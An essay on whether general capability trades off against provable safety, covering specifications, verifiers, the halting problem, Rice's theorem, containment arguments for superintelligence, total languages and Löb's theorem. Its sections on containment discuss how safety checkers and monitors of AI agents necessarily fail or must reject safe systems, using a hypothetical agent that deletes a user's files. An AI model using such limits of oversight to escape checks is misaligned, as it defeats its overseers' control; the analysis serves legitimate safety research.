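# Is there a fundamental tradeoff between general capability and verifiable safety guarantees?

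## What counts as a safety guarantee, and what would the tradeoff be?

A safety guarantee for an AI system is a conclusion that the system meets a precise requirement. It must state its assumptions and be supported by either a mathematical proof or an error probability. Engineers have such guarantees for some conventional software, including compilers and flight controllers. Nobody has one for the overall behaviour of a leading AI model, and one seems further off as these models become more capable. Some researchers think this reflects a fundamental tradeoff between capability and provable safety that holds for any method. Others attribute it to current methods, and a few have proposed "guaranteed safe" AI, whose actions would come with quantitative safety proofs.

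The disagreement is partly about words. "Guarantee", "capability" and "tradeoff" each have several meanings, and an argument that works for one meaning often fails for another.

### A sorting routine and a harmless assistant

A specification states precisely what a program must do, and even a one-line specification can leave out something everybody wants. For a sorting routine, the full specification is that, for every input list, the output is in ascending order and contains exactly the items of the input. *No Certificate for Alignment* (Agarwal, 2026) uses sorting as the model of a task that one can prove correct, but mentions only the ordering. A routine that always returned an empty list would meet that requirement.

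A verifier is a procedure that decides whether a system meets its specification, or tries to prove that it does. A successful verifier may also produce a certificate, which is evidence that anyone can check without trusting whoever made it. For a sorting routine, the certificate would usually be a formal proof written for a proof assistant, a program such as Lean that checks every step. Finding the proof can be very laborious, but checking it takes only a small program called the kernel. The Lean project (2026) lists kernels written in C++, Rust and Lean itself, so a reader who doubts one kernel can check the same proof with others.

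Every proof relies on a trusted base, the parts that must be correct but have not themselves been proved correct. A 2026 test showed how this base can fail. AI agents had written a version of zlib, a widely used compression library, in Lean and proved that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026), the programmer Kiran Gopinathan describes setting another AI agent to attack it with fuzzers, programs that feed software mutated inputs. After 105 million runs, the agent had found no memory errors in the Lean application code. It did find one in the Lean runtime, the C++ code on which every Lean program relies, and a way to crash the archive parser, about which nobody had proved anything.

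The other incident was a short, invalid proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that Lean marked as checked, which the security company Trail of Bits published in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026). Lean's logical definition of one string function disagreed with the compiled version, and anything can be proved from a contradiction. The kernel was not at fault. The proof needed an option that adds the compiler to the trusted base. Lean's list of a proof's axioms shows when someone has used that option, so it is worth checking what a certificate assumes as well as whether it passes.

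Nobody can write a full specification for an assistant instructed never to harm anyone. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, gives several reasons. People disagree about what the target should be. Where they agree, their behaviour is incomplete evidence of what they want, and the consequences of an action depend on facts that may be unknown. The target also changes, partly because AI systems in wide use change what people will accept. In one of Großmann's examples, a system helps a drug company optimise a protein interaction. The help is harmless as far as anyone knows at the time, but it becomes dangerous when a pathogen turns up that relies on a closely related interaction. A full specification of "no harm" would have had to cover that pathogen before anyone had seen it.

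One can specify only part of the instruction, such as a rule that the assistant may call only tools on an approved list. A verifier can check this rule, but a proof that the assistant follows it does not show that the approved tools can do no harm.

### Proofs, bounds and test results

A proof applies to every input the specification covers, including those nobody has thought of. A statistical bound is weaker. If 3,000 inputs drawn independently and at random produce no failure, one can conclude with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about one in a thousand. That conclusion holds only if future inputs come from the same source, so it doesn't apply when an adversary picks them.

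Most evidence about AI systems is weaker still. It is a record of how a system did on certain tests, with no argument that the results hold for other inputs. Such a record may be good evidence, but it is not a guarantee. Gopinathan's 105 million runs are an example. The fuzzers searched for crashes and did not sample ordinary use, so the runs don't provide a failure rate.

### What one can ask of a verifier

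A verifier is sound if it never approves a system that breaks the specification. It is complete if it approves every system that meets the specification, and tractable if its running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem. Any one of these properties is easy to achieve. For example, a verifier can be sound and tractable by rejecting every system, or complete and tractable by approving every system.

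Agarwal argues that for AI alignment any two of the three can be achieved together, but never all three. Agarwal's example is a toy system that takes a number between 0 and 1 and outputs 1 if the number exceeds a threshold. The system counts as aligned if the threshold is at most 0.05. Tests cannot distinguish a threshold of 0.04 from one of 0.06 unless some test number falls between them, and some gap remains however many tests one runs. This is right about testing, but a verifier that can read the program can compare the threshold with 0.05 directly, without running any tests. Half of Agarwal's argument assumes that the verifier learns about the system only by querying it, and much of verification uses other methods.

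The other half rests on computational difficulty. A yes-or-no question is decidable if some procedure always stops with the right answer. Questions about what an arbitrary computer program will do are in general undecidable, a result known as Rice's theorem. NP-complete problems are decidable but probably slow to solve. Each "yes" answer has evidence that a computer can check quickly, as it can check a completed sudoku, and a fast method for solving any one of these problems would give a fast method for every problem whose "yes" answers can be checked this way. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists. As Agarwal notes, Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that checking even simple properties of a common kind of neural network is NP-complete. A computer can quickly confirm that the network fails on a given input, but finding such an input, or proving that none exists,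 may take time exponential in the size of the network.

Both terms describe the worst case over a whole class of problems. A particular member of the class may be easy.

### Three meanings of "more powerful"

A neural network is a mathematical function whose parameters are numbers that a training procedure adjusts until the function's outputs fit the examples. In a ReLU network, the kind that Katz and colleagues studied, each unit adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. A language model is a very large network that predicts the next fragment of a text. A language model agent is a program that runs such a model in a loop, carries out the actions the model writes, such as running code or sending a message, and feeds the results back to the model. A programmer who writes a sorting routine knows why it works and can use that knowledge in a proof,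 but nobody has comparable knowledge of a trained network, because nobody chose its parameters by hand.

When people call one system more powerful than another, they may be referring to expressiveness, size or general capability. Expressiveness is a property of a class of systems, and is the range of functions or behaviours that its members can represent. Size and general capability are properties of a single system. General capability is how well the system does across many kinds of task, including tasks its makers did not foresee. A sorting routine written in C comes from a class of practically unlimited expressiveness, but it is tiny and only sorts. The tables that list the outcome of every chess position with seven pieces or fewer fill many terabytes, but they are useless for anything else.

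The theorems are mostly about expressiveness or size, while the worry about AI is about general capability. Applying the theorems to that worry requires a further premise that generally capable systems must be large, must come from an expressive class, and cannot have the kind of structure that makes a sorting routine easy to verify.

### Four claims under one name

At least four different claims pass for "the tradeoff":

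1. No procedure can verify every system in an expressive class.
2. The cost of verification grows out of reach as systems get larger.
3. Systems restricted so that someone can verify them perform worse.
4. The broader the task, the less of what matters anyone can specify.

The claim about every system has the strongest mathematical support but perhaps the least practical relevance, because a developer needs to verify only one system and has some choice over how to build it. Großmann, who relies on these results, acknowledges that they concern the worst case and leave open whether restricted systems can be verified. *The Alignment Trap* (2025) draws a stronger conclusion from them, that no capability-preserving alignment method can avoid the computational burden of verification. Its proof plants a trap in the system and hides it with a pseudorandom function, whose outputs no efficient test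 can distinguish from random ones. Such a system could plausibly exist, but the proof does not establish whether training produces anything like it. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) also derives a limit on any fixed verifier, but recommends working within it by attaching a certificate to each behaviour. Certificates make checking easy, but someone still has to find them.

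Whether verification becomes impractical depends on how fast the work it requires grows for the systems people actually build, and better tools or designs that are easier to verify can change that. Of the four claims, only the one about performance describes a tradeoff in the everyday sense, where getting a guarantee means giving up some of what the system could otherwise do. It is also the easiest to test, because researchers can build one system with the guarantee and one without it, then compare them. The answer could easily differ between aircraft control and conversation, for example.

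Even a perfect verifier would not solve the specification problem. Unlimited computing power would settle any question about the sorting routine, but it would not supply a specification of harmlessness for the assistant. Teaching the specification by example instead of writing it doesn't help much either. Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human–AI Alignment*, shows that a finite sample from a large space of situations systematically under-covers rare situations with high losses. Nayebi recommends focusing oversight on the safety-critical parts of the space rather than spreading it evenly, but this requires someone to identify those parts.

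### Levesque and Brachman on expressiveness

The idea of such a tradeoff is older than modern neural networks. In the 1980s, many AI researchers built programs that drew conclusions from a knowledge base, a store of explicit statements. Levesque and Brachman (1985) argued in *A Fundamental Tradeoff in Knowledge Representation and Reasoning* that the more a language for such statements can express, the harder it becomes to reason in it correctly. They put the ordinary database at one extreme, where answering a question amounts to looking things up and counting. They put first-order logic, the standard logic of "all", "some", "or" and "not", at the other extreme, where no procedure can always decide whether a conclusion follows.

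On their account, the richer language mainly adds the ability to leave facts unspecified. A database can record that Bill is Sue's parent. First-order logic can also record that either Bill or George is, without specifying which, and the program then has to reason through both cases. Thirty such either-or statements produce about a billion combinations, as Brachman and Levesque (2005) calculate in their course slides.

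*The Tractability of Subsumption in Frame-Based Description Languages* (Brachman and Levesque, 1984) compares two small languages for describing categories, such as "person whose every friend is a doctor". The task is to decide whether one description necessarily includes another, as "person with at least two children" includes "person with at least three male children". In the smaller language, an algorithm can do this in time proportional to the square of the length of the descriptions. The larger language adds one operator, which narrows a relation, so it can express "every male friend" where the smaller language allows only "every friend". With that operator, the task becomes at least as hard as deciding whether one sentence of propositional logic implies another, for which nobody expects a polynomial-time algorithm. Brachman and Levesque call the difficulty of the task "perilously sensitive"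 to small changes in the language. Bernhard Nebel, writing in *Artificial Intelligence* in 1988, extended the hardness result to any non-trivial description language, including one in a working system that people had believed tractable.

Levesque and Brachman conceded that a reasoning program might do well on most questions. They thought a mathematician could tolerate an occasional hopeless question, but a robot that has to know whether it is raining before it acts could not, and nobody seemed able to characterise an average case. Doyle and Patil (1991), in *Two Theses of Knowledge Representation*, replied that a system's usefulness depends on more than how much computation its worst query takes. Levesque and Brachman held that each language makes some tradeoff between expressiveness and tractability and that no single language is best, and they did not tell designers to choose the weakest.

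The result is suggestive but limited evidence about AI safety. It supports the claim about every system in an expressive class, and it shows that difficulty can increase abruptly when one operator is added. It does not show that a system that does more things is harder to verify, because the two languages differed in what a person could write in them.

### Floridi's conjecture

Forty years later the philosopher Luciano Floridi, in *A Conjecture on a Fundamental Trade-Off between Certainty and Scope* (2025), tried to put the whole idea into one inequality. Let M be an AI mechanism that computes a function f from a set of inputs I to a set of outputs O, and let Spec(x) be the correct answer to input x. Floridi defines certainty as one minus the highest error probability on any input ("sup" stands for the least upper bound over all x in I):

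C(M) = 1 − sup Pr[f(x) ≠ Spec(x)]

Scope is the combined complexity of the two sets:

S(M) = K(I) + K(O)

Here K is Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that prints a description of the set. The conjecture is that there is a constant k, between 0 and 1 and the same for all systems, such that every "sufficiently expressive" M obeys

C(M) × S(M) ≤ k

A system with certainty 1 could then have a scope of at most k, and any system with a larger scope would make errors that training and engineering could not remove. Floridi invited others to refute the conjecture, either mathematically or with a working system that is essentially perfectly reliable and has wide-ranging competence. If he had to choose, he expected the conjecture to prove to be an empirical regularity rather than a theorem.

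*No Universal Hyperbola* (Immediato, 2025) refutes the conjecture mathematically under both standard versions of Kolmogorov complexity. In the version where programs must mark their own end, every description needs at least one bit, so scope is never below 2. Yet the inequality requires any system with certainty of one half or more to have a scope below 2. Even a pocket calculator, Floridi's own example of a narrow and infallible machine, violates it. For the other version, Immediato constructs a machine that exactly implements any chosen specification on a finite set of outputs, as a look-up table would. The machine never errs, and its scope can be made arbitrarily large by choosing a set whose shortest description is long enough, so a larger k would not make the inequality hold either. Immediato argues that excluding all such finite mechanisms as not "sufficiently expressive" would also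 exclude the cases that motivated the conjecture.

Floridi's intuition survives the disproof, since a look-up table is hardly the broad and reliable system he had in mind. But the disproof exposes problems with his measures of scope and certainty. A few lines of code can print every string of up to a million characters, so the set of all prompts up to that length has a tiny Kolmogorov complexity, although Floridi treats a language model's range of prompts as very large in scope. If a system always gives the same answer to the same input, a single mistake on any input reduces its certainty to zero, the same score as if every answer were wrong. In response to an earlier version of the formula, which Floridi has since corrected, Immediato (2025) had already objected in *Epistemic Trade-Off* that no algorithm computes Kolmogorov complexity, so no engineer could use the inequality to assess a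 real design. Immediato also objected that the conjecture treats reliability as a property of the machine alone, when it depends on the people and the setting around it.

The definition of certainty also requires a correct answer for every input, and better measures of scope would not remove that requirement. Unlike a calculation, a request for advice or a poem usually has no correct answer, so C(M) is undefined for an open-ended assistant until somebody supplies Spec(x) for such requests.

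## Do the halting problem and Rice's theorem rule out guarantees for general AI?

The claim that no procedure can verify every system in an expressive class rests on two theorems about computer programs. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide, for every program and every input, whether the program will stop or run forever. Henry Gordon Rice extended this in 1953 to almost every question about what a program computes. These theorems don't imply that nobody can guarantee the safety of a sufficiently general AI system, though several writers have drawn that conclusion from them.

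### From halting to harm

Turing's question is known as the halting problem. Suppose a program H always gave the correct answer. One could then write a program D that takes the text of any program and uses H to check whether that program would stop when given its own text. D then runs forever if H outputs "stops", and stops if H outputs "runs forever". When D is given its own text, it does the opposite of what H's output says it will do. H is therefore wrong about D, so H cannot exist.

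A perfect safety checker cannot exist either, because it could do H's job. Let the forbidden act be deleting a user's files, and suppose a checker could read the code of any agent and correctly report whether the agent will ever do this. Take any program P and any input x, and write an agent with two instructions:

1. Run P on x in a sealed environment, where P cannot touch the user's files.
2. Delete the user's files.

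The agent reaches the second instruction only if P stops on x, so it is unsafe if P stops and safe if P runs forever. A checker that could always determine whether the agent is safe would therefore solve the halting problem. No program can do that, however well designed it is or however much computing power it has.

Rice's theorem is that no program can decide a non-trivial semantic property for all programs. A property is semantic if it depends only on which outputs a program gives for which inputs, and non-trivial if some programs have it and others lack it. The proof reuses the construction above. Take a program G that has the property, and build a new program that first runs a program P on an input x and then behaves like G. The new program computes what G computes if P stops, and never answers if P runs forever, so deciding whether it has the property would decide whether P stops. (If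 programs that never answer also have the property, start from a G that lacks it.) Questions about a program's text, such as its length or whether it contains an instruction to delete files, are not semantic and are easy to decide.

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) apply the theorem to AI in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*. They assume we have a function that correctly marks each output as acceptable or not. Even with this function, it is undecidable whether all of an arbitrary system's outputs will be acceptable.

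If an agent will delete the files, running it in a simulation for long enough will reveal this, but no procedure can confirm the safety of every safe agent. A checker that always gives an answer can still be sound, provided that it rejects some safe agents. The simplest example rejects any agent whose code contains an instruction to delete files. It rejects the two-instruction agent above even when P runs forever and the agent therefore never deletes the files.

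### The argument that superintelligence cannot be contained

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) is the best-known application of the halting problem to AI. It describes a control system in which one part decides whether a machine's program, given the current state of the world, would harm humans, and another part blocks the program if so. It then constructs a program that runs an arbitrary computation and afterwards calls a procedure named HarmHumans(). To decide whether this program would harm humans, the first part would have to decide whether the computation halts. No algorithm can do that for every computation, so the first part cannot exist.

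"Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained" extends the argument from arbitrary programs to a superintelligence by assuming that the machine can simulate any program, that the state of the world can include any input to that program, and that the machine's programming language contains an explicit operation that harms humans. The paper concludes that containment is incomputable and that, in practice, any method for deciding whether a machine is harmful will have a nonzero error rate.

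However, a checker that blocks everything it cannot prove harmless will make mistakes, but they can all be false alarms. In that case, the theorem implies that the checker is less useful, but doesn't settle whether any harm gets through.

Alfonseca and colleagues consider restricting the machine to programs that people can verify, but reject the idea. They argue that a superintelligence would be written in a Turing-complete language, which can express any computation a computer can carry out, and would take the whole world as its input. But C is also Turing-complete, and people can still prove that a sorting routine written in C is correct.

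*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), by researchers at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, makes a similar reply. It points out that no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, yet Pythagoras' theorem has a proof. It adds that engineers could build an AI that does not execute arbitrary subroutines. This is less persuasive now that language model agents routinely write and run code, but some guarantees are possible without that restriction. A web browser runs whatever program a page sends it, yet its designers can stop all those programs from reading the user's files by giving them no instruction that does so. A proof that the browser enforces this would cover every page without anyone having to predict what any page will do.

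Some of the pessimism comes from treating prediction and safety as one goal. Haider's *The Impossibility of AI Containment* defines complete control as the ability to fully predict an AI's actions and ensure that it meets safety requirements in every scenario. A guarantee requires only the safety part, which the browser meets without being fully predictable.

For file deletion, the restriction rules out no safe behaviour. Suppose an agent's code contains an instruction to delete the user's files, but the agent never reaches it. Replacing that instruction with one that stops the agent leaves its behaviour unchanged, and the new version passes a simple check that the code contains no delete instruction. Every safe agent therefore has an equivalent that a trivial checker approves, even though no checker can sort all the original agents correctly.

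This works because one can recognise the forbidden act from a single instruction. Harm to people can't be recognised this way, because an assistant can do harm with a sentence of bad advice without any single instruction in its code being harmful. The HarmHumans() operation that Alfonseca and colleagues assume is a placeholder for something nobody knows how to specify.

A more recent paper, *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI* (Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues, 2026), draws a stronger conclusion than theirs. It presents what it describes as a proof that misalignment is inevitable, based partly on the halting problem, and recommends having many agents with different motivations keep each other in check. That recommendation may have merit, but undecidability cannot show that misalignment is inevitable. If every agent were misaligned, a checker could answer "misaligned"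 every time and always be right. The question can be undecidable only if some agents are aligned and others aren't.

### One program and its proof

People who want to build verified AI often answer the halting problem by saying that they intend to design a system they can verify, not to verify arbitrary software. This is logically correct, because Turing's theorem rules out a single procedure that decides, for every program, whether it halts. A developer who writes a program together with its proof doesn't need such a procedure.

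People can solve particular cases of a problem that is undecidable in general. The busy beaver problem is a good illustration, although Alfonseca and colleagues use it to make the opposite point. A Turing machine is an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape. A busy beaver is one that leaves the most symbols on a blank tape before halting, out of all machines with the same number of internal states. No method finds the busy beaver for every number of states. In 2021, Alfonseca and colleagues reported that about 40 five-state machines had resisted all attempts to show whether they halt. In 2024, an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge used arguments suited to particular machines to determine whether each remaining five-state machine halts, and checked the whole proof in the proof assistant now called Rocq.

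Still, it can be very hard to tell whether a particular program will ever stop, and not only when somebody designed it to be hard, as CSER's reply suggests. A few lines of code can search for whole numbers that violate Fermat's Last Theorem and stop if they find any. Mathematicians needed more than three centuries to show that this program never stops.

Some safe programs also have no proof of safety. If every safe agent had one in some fixed and reliable formal system, a computer could settle any case by running the agent while searching for a proof. Eventually, either the agent would do something unsafe or the search would find a proof, which would again solve the halting problem. So a developer cannot build an agent first and count on finding a proof later. This is a serious warning about present AI models, which nobody designs with a proof in mind, but it isn't evidence that any particular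 model lacks one.

### Deployed models are finite

Turing's theorem applies to machines with unlimited memory, which no real machine has. A computer with M bits of memory has at most 2^M possible states. If it runs for more than 2^M steps without outside input, it must have repeated a state and will loop forever. One can therefore decide whether it halts by counting steps.

The argument is even simpler for a single reply from a language model, because the model has a finite number of possible inputs. It processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and its context window is the maximum number it can take in at once. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a window of only 1,000, there are about 10^5000 possible inputs, and in principle one could run the model on each of them. Agarwal therefore accepts that Rice's theorem does not cover deployed models with fixed windows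 and finite precision.

The obstacle is computation time, since nobody could run anything 10^5000 times. A time-limited version of Turing's halting argument shows that no general method can predict what programs will do within a given number of steps much faster than by running them. Specific systems may allow shortcuts, but exact verification is NP-complete even for simple ReLU networks.

Writers who apply Rice's theorem to language models usually cite proofs that transformers, the type of neural network inside these models, are Turing-complete. These proofs rely on idealisations. According to *A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (2025), the first proof needed numbers of arbitrary precision, extra numbers that mark each token's position, and hard-max attention. Attention is how a transformer combines information from different positions in the text. Hard-max attention reads only from the best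 match instead of taking a weighted average.

Precision is the most important of these, because a number with unlimited digits can store unlimited information. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (Brösamle and Eckstein, 2026) reviews a construction in which the digits of the network's internal numbers encode the simulated machine's entire state, so the network needs more digits as the machine uses more memory. Li and Wang avoided the need for more digits in *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete* (2025). Their transformer has a fixed number of parameters and fixed precision, but its context window has to grow with the memory the computation uses.

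Cui, Wei and He (2026), in *Position*, object that most such results describe a family of transformers that grow with the length of the input, while a company deploys one model with one context window. They show that a fixed model's computing power depends mainly on what the surrounding software does with text that no longer fits in the window. If the software replaces old text with a summary, the whole system has a constant amount of memory and cannot check whether two sufficiently long strings are identical. If the software appends each new token to the end of a queue and moves the window along, the system has memory in proportion to its input. If the model can read and write an external memory without limit, the system can be Turing-complete.

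*On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (Qiao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proves that a single fixed transformer with finite precision cannot do arithmetic on expressions of every length, even if it writes out intermediate steps. It also proves that an agent made of two such transformers, a memory and some very simple tools can simulate any Turing machine, one step per round of its loop.

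They also tested three open models on 1,300 arithmetic expressions with up to 30 operators. On the longest expressions, the agent version of each model beat the same model answering in one go by 18 to 35 percentage points. On short ones, the agent version sometimes did worse, because each extra step can introduce an error.

The loop and memory that improved the results bring the system within reach of Turing's theorem only if both are unlimited. The arithmetic needed about 30 rounds, so an agent with a cap of 1,000 rounds and a fixed amount of memory could have made the same gains. Its behaviour would be decidable, so these gains don't establish a tradeoff between capability and verifiability.

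### Systems that always halt

Melo and colleagues would make limits of this kind compulsory. A neural network that passes its input once through a fixed number of layers always finishes, but the agent loop around it may not, so they want every AI system to be guaranteed to reach a final state after finitely many steps. A step counter could cut the system off, or its reward could fall with time until it would lose more by continuing than it could gain from any result. The reward scheme is weaker because it works only if the system pursues the reward its designers wrote, and that is what Melo and colleagues set out to verify.

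They state that guaranteed halting also makes the system's other properties decidable, including its alignment. This is true in their example, where every input is L bits long, because one can run the system on all 2^L possible inputs and check the results.

Even if every agent is guaranteed to halt, no checker can decide whether each one is safe when inputs can be of any length. Given a program P and an input x, we can build an agent that receives a whole number n and runs P on x for n steps. If P has stopped by then, the agent deletes the user's files. Otherwise, it replies "done". This agent always halts, but it is safe on every input only if P never stops on x. A checker that could handle all such agents would therefore solve the halting problem.

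This objection does not apply to the counter if its limit is the same for all inputs. An agent that stops within a million steps can read at most a million symbols, so there are only finitely many cases to check. The fixed limit makes the question decidable, which halting alone would not do. Melo and colleagues recognise that a finite number of cases may still be too many to check. They ask for limits closer to 2^80 than to 2^1,000,000, and for only about 32 final states, so that specialists can examine each state.

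Another proposal is to build large systems from parts and operations that preserve the desired property. This is straightforward for halting, because a finite sequence of steps that each halt will also halt. It is harder for harmlessness, because two answers that are harmless separately may be dangerous together.

### The price of a language in which everything halts

The design of a programming language can also guarantee halting. Most languages allow a loop to run until some condition is met, which may never happen. If a language allows only loops whose number of rounds is fixed before they start, every program halts. Computer scientists call a language total if all its programs halt on all inputs.

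No total language can express every function that a computer can calculate with certainty of finishing. To see why, list all the programs in the language that take a whole number and return one, and call them p₁, p₂, p₃ and so on. Then define a function d by

d(n) = pₙ(n) + 1

Anyone can compute d(n) by finding the nth program, running it on n, and adding 1 to the result, since the run always finishes. But d gives a different answer from the nth program on input n, for every n, so no program in the language computes d. Adding d to the language doesn't help, because the larger language is missing another function.

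The argument also covers any sound checker for halting, because the programs it approves form a total language. Undecidability implies that such a checker must reject some programs that always halt, but this argument also shows that it must reject every program that computes a function like d. So a guarantee of halting reduces expressiveness, whereas the guarantee against deleting files did not.

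Even when the total language can express a function, the program may have to be far longer than in a general language. Manuel Blum proved this in *On the Size of Machines* (1967), and Robert Harper explains the result in a blog post, *Old Neglected Theorems Are Still Theorems* (2014). For any computable rate of growth f, such as f(n) = 2^(2^n), there is a function that has a program of at most n characters in a general language but whose shortest program in the total language has more than f(n) characters.

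The proof uses diagonalization again. For any number n, only finitely many programs in the total language have f(n) characters or fewer. Call them p₁ to pₘ. Let g(i) = pᵢ(i) + 1 for i from 1 to m, and let g(i) = 0 for every other input. Then g differs from each pᵢ on input i, so any program for g in the total language must be longer than f(n) characters. Such a program exists, because it only needs a table of the values g(1) to g(m).

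A program for g can be much shorter in a general language. It needs an interpreter for the total language, a rule for calculating f, and the number n. The interpreter and the rule have a fixed length, and writing n takes only as many characters as n has digits. If n is large enough, the whole program has fewer than n characters.

Harper explains that a program in a total language must contain the proof of its own termination in its code, while in a general language that proof is separate and optional.

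Among the classical results on computability, Blum's theorem is the one that shows a definite drawback of restricting the language, which is that some functions need much longer programs. This drawback would hardly ever affect practical systems. Any program in a general language can be put inside a loop that simulates it for at most 2^100 steps. The result fits in a total language of the kind described above, is longer than the original by a fixed amount, and gives the same answer whenever the original finishes within the limit. A computer that performed a billion billion steps per second would need about 40,000 years to reach that limit. The functions in Blum's theorem can therefore require much longer programs only because of inputs on which the short program would take more than 2^100 steps.

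The same calculation shows that a guarantee of halting adds little safety by itself, since the agent could still run for up to 40,000 years. A useful limit would be far shorter and might cut off work that people want done. How much work would be lost depends on the task, and Blum's theorem gives no estimate of it.

### What the first claim establishes

No procedure can verify every system in an expressive class, so a regulator certifying AI systems cannot promise to accept any code and always return the right verdict. It must either reject some safe systems or require developers to supply a proof or build within limits that make checking possible.

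These theorems do not show whether a particular model has a proof of safety, or whether a more capable model would be harder to verify. General capability matters to the argument mainly because a capable assistant will write and run programs for its users, and no general method can answer every question about what those programs will do, such as whether a script would ever finish given unlimited time and memory. The surrounding software can still enforce limits on all programs, like the browser's rule about files. Computability theory does not determine how much of what people mean by safety such limits could cover.

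## Can a system be trusted never to err, match human reasoning and improve itself?

Turing's proof works by giving a program its own text. Several papers from 2025 and 2026 apply this technique to AI systems and reach conclusions more relevant to the worry about general capability. They conclude that an error-free system that people trust cannot match human reasoning, and that no algorithm can certify that a system will stay safe as it rewrites itself. The proofs are short enough to check. The core theorems mostly hold, but they depend heavily on strict definitions, and two of the papers draw a conclusion that their theorem does not support.

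### A program that does the opposite

*Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence* (Panigrahy and Sharan, 2025) proves that no AI system can be accurate, trusted and human-level at once. A system may abstain from answering a question, for example by outputting "don't know", and it is accurate if every answer it does give is correct. People trust a system if they assume it is accurate, whatever their reasons. A system is human-level if it has some chance of solving each problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

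The 2025 version called an accurate system "safe" and a human-level one "AGI". The version published at the FORC 2026 conference, *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, uses the more modest terms "accurate" and "human-level". These fit better, since a system that always outputs "don't know" is perfectly accurate.

The main task is to decide whether a given program halts on every input. Let A be an AI system that attempts this task and always finishes. As in Turing's proof, we can write a program G that runs A on G's own text, loops forever if A outputs "halts", and stops otherwise.

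An accurate A never outputs "halts" for G, because doing so would make that answer wrong. G halts as a result, so "does not halt" would also be wrong, and A has to abstain. But anyone who assumes that A is accurate can follow this reasoning and conclude that G halts. That person has a short proof of an answer that A can never output, so A is not human-level.

A longer construction covers systems that use randomness or might never finish. The program now takes two inputs, a program P and a trace T that records every step of a run of A. If T is a valid record of A concluding that P always halts, the program runs P on the pair (P, T) and puts "Not" in front of the result. Otherwise it returns 0. If A is accurate, the program runs P only when P always halts, so the program also halts on every input. If some run of A concluded that this program always halts, then the program, given its own text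 and the record of that run, would have to produce an output equal to that same output with "Not" in front.

Panigrahy and Sharan conclude that A can never reach this verdict. Strictly, the program would call itself forever and produce no output, so the verdict would be false rather than contradictory. The theorem still holds, because it assumes that A is accurate.

The same idea works for planning. We can treat a program as a puzzle in which each state of the computer's memory is a position, each step of the program is a move, and halting is the goal. The puzzle then has a solution exactly when the program halts. Every accurate and trusted planner abstains on at least one puzzle that people can easily prove has no solution.

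Graph reachability is the problem of deciding whether a path connects two points in a finite network. Searching the whole network would always give A the answer, so the result is a minimum running time for A. On some networks of size T, an accurate A needs almost T steps, while someone who trusts A can prove the answer with a short proof whose length doesn't depend on T. The gap therefore remains even for finite systems, where halting is decidable.

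The FORC version adds a safety result about a checker that has to decide whether programs ever enter a harmful state. It constructs a program that runs the checker on the program's own text, enters the harmful state if the checker outputs "harmless", and otherwise does something innocuous. An accurate checker must abstain on this program, which makes the program harmless. The abstention hardly seems a loss, since nobody would want to deploy a program that does harm if it is certified harmless.

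### How much rests on the definitions

The person's advantage over A depends on the unproven premise that A is accurate. If that premise is false, G may run forever and the person's "proof" is worthless. A second AI system that assumed A was accurate could also correctly output "halts" for G. The same argument works if A is replaced with a careful mathematician called Alice. If a program asks Alice whether it halts and then does the opposite, she cannot give a correct answer, but a colleague who trusts her can. So the theorem shows a gap between any reasoner and an outside observer, whether each is a person or a machine. Panigrahy and Sharan distance their result from the claim by Roger Penrose and John Lucas that Gödel's theorem shows human minds surpass any machine.

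For the first version of G, trust isn't even necessary. A always finishes, so anyone can run G and watch it stop.

The definition of human-level reasoning is also very demanding, since a system that solved every problem any mathematician has ever posed would still fail it by abstaining on G. Panigrahy and Sharan accept that their results concern the worst case, but suggest that a program may well call a general-purpose system to analyze that same program. This is plausible, since a coding agent may ask a model to review code that calls the same model. But the call causes a problem only if the program then does the opposite of what the model outputs. Retraining A to handle G doesn't help, as they point out, because one can write a new G for the retrained system, but each new G is just as contrived.

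The argument fails if we allow a small error rate. Suppose people trust only that A is wrong on fewer than one in a million programs from some source. They can no longer infer that G halts, because A may be wrong about G.

Panigrahy and Sharan do offer a version for calibrated systems, but their definition of calibration is also strict. A system is usually called calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the cases to which it gives a 70% chance come true. Their definition applies to each program separately. If A outputs "halts" with probability p on a program, that program must halt with a probability within 0.25 of p. They then build a program that repeatedly samples A's answers about the program itself, estimates whether A outputs "halts" more than half the time, and does the opposite. They conclude that A must always abstain on this program, even though the program halts with a probability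 of at least 0.99.

The proof shows only that A never outputs "halts". Under the paper's definition, A could output "does not halt" a fifth of the time and still count as calibrated. More importantly, the result does not apply to a system that is calibrated on average.

### Löb's theorem and the trusted successor

The person settles the question about G by adding the premise that A is reliable. A formal system cannot in general add this premise about itself, and an agent that wants to build its own successor faces a problem for the same reason.

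Let S be a formal system that includes ordinary arithmetic, and let Prov(X) be the statement that S proves X. One might hope that S could vouch for its own proofs by proving "if Prov(X), then X" for every statement X. Martin Löb showed in 1955 that it can do so only for statements it already proves. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) gives the theorem in symbols, where ⊢ means "proves":

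if S ⊢ (Prov(X) → X), then S ⊢ X

One proof uses Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which says that no consistent system of this kind proves its own consistency. Suppose S proves "if Prov(X), then X". Add the axiom "X is false" to S. The enlarged system proves that S does not prove X. But S does not prove X exactly when the enlarged system is consistent, so the enlarged system has proved its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem it must be inconsistent, so S proves X. Taking X to be "0 = 1" shows that a system that proves "if Prov(X), then X" for every X also proves that 0 = 1.

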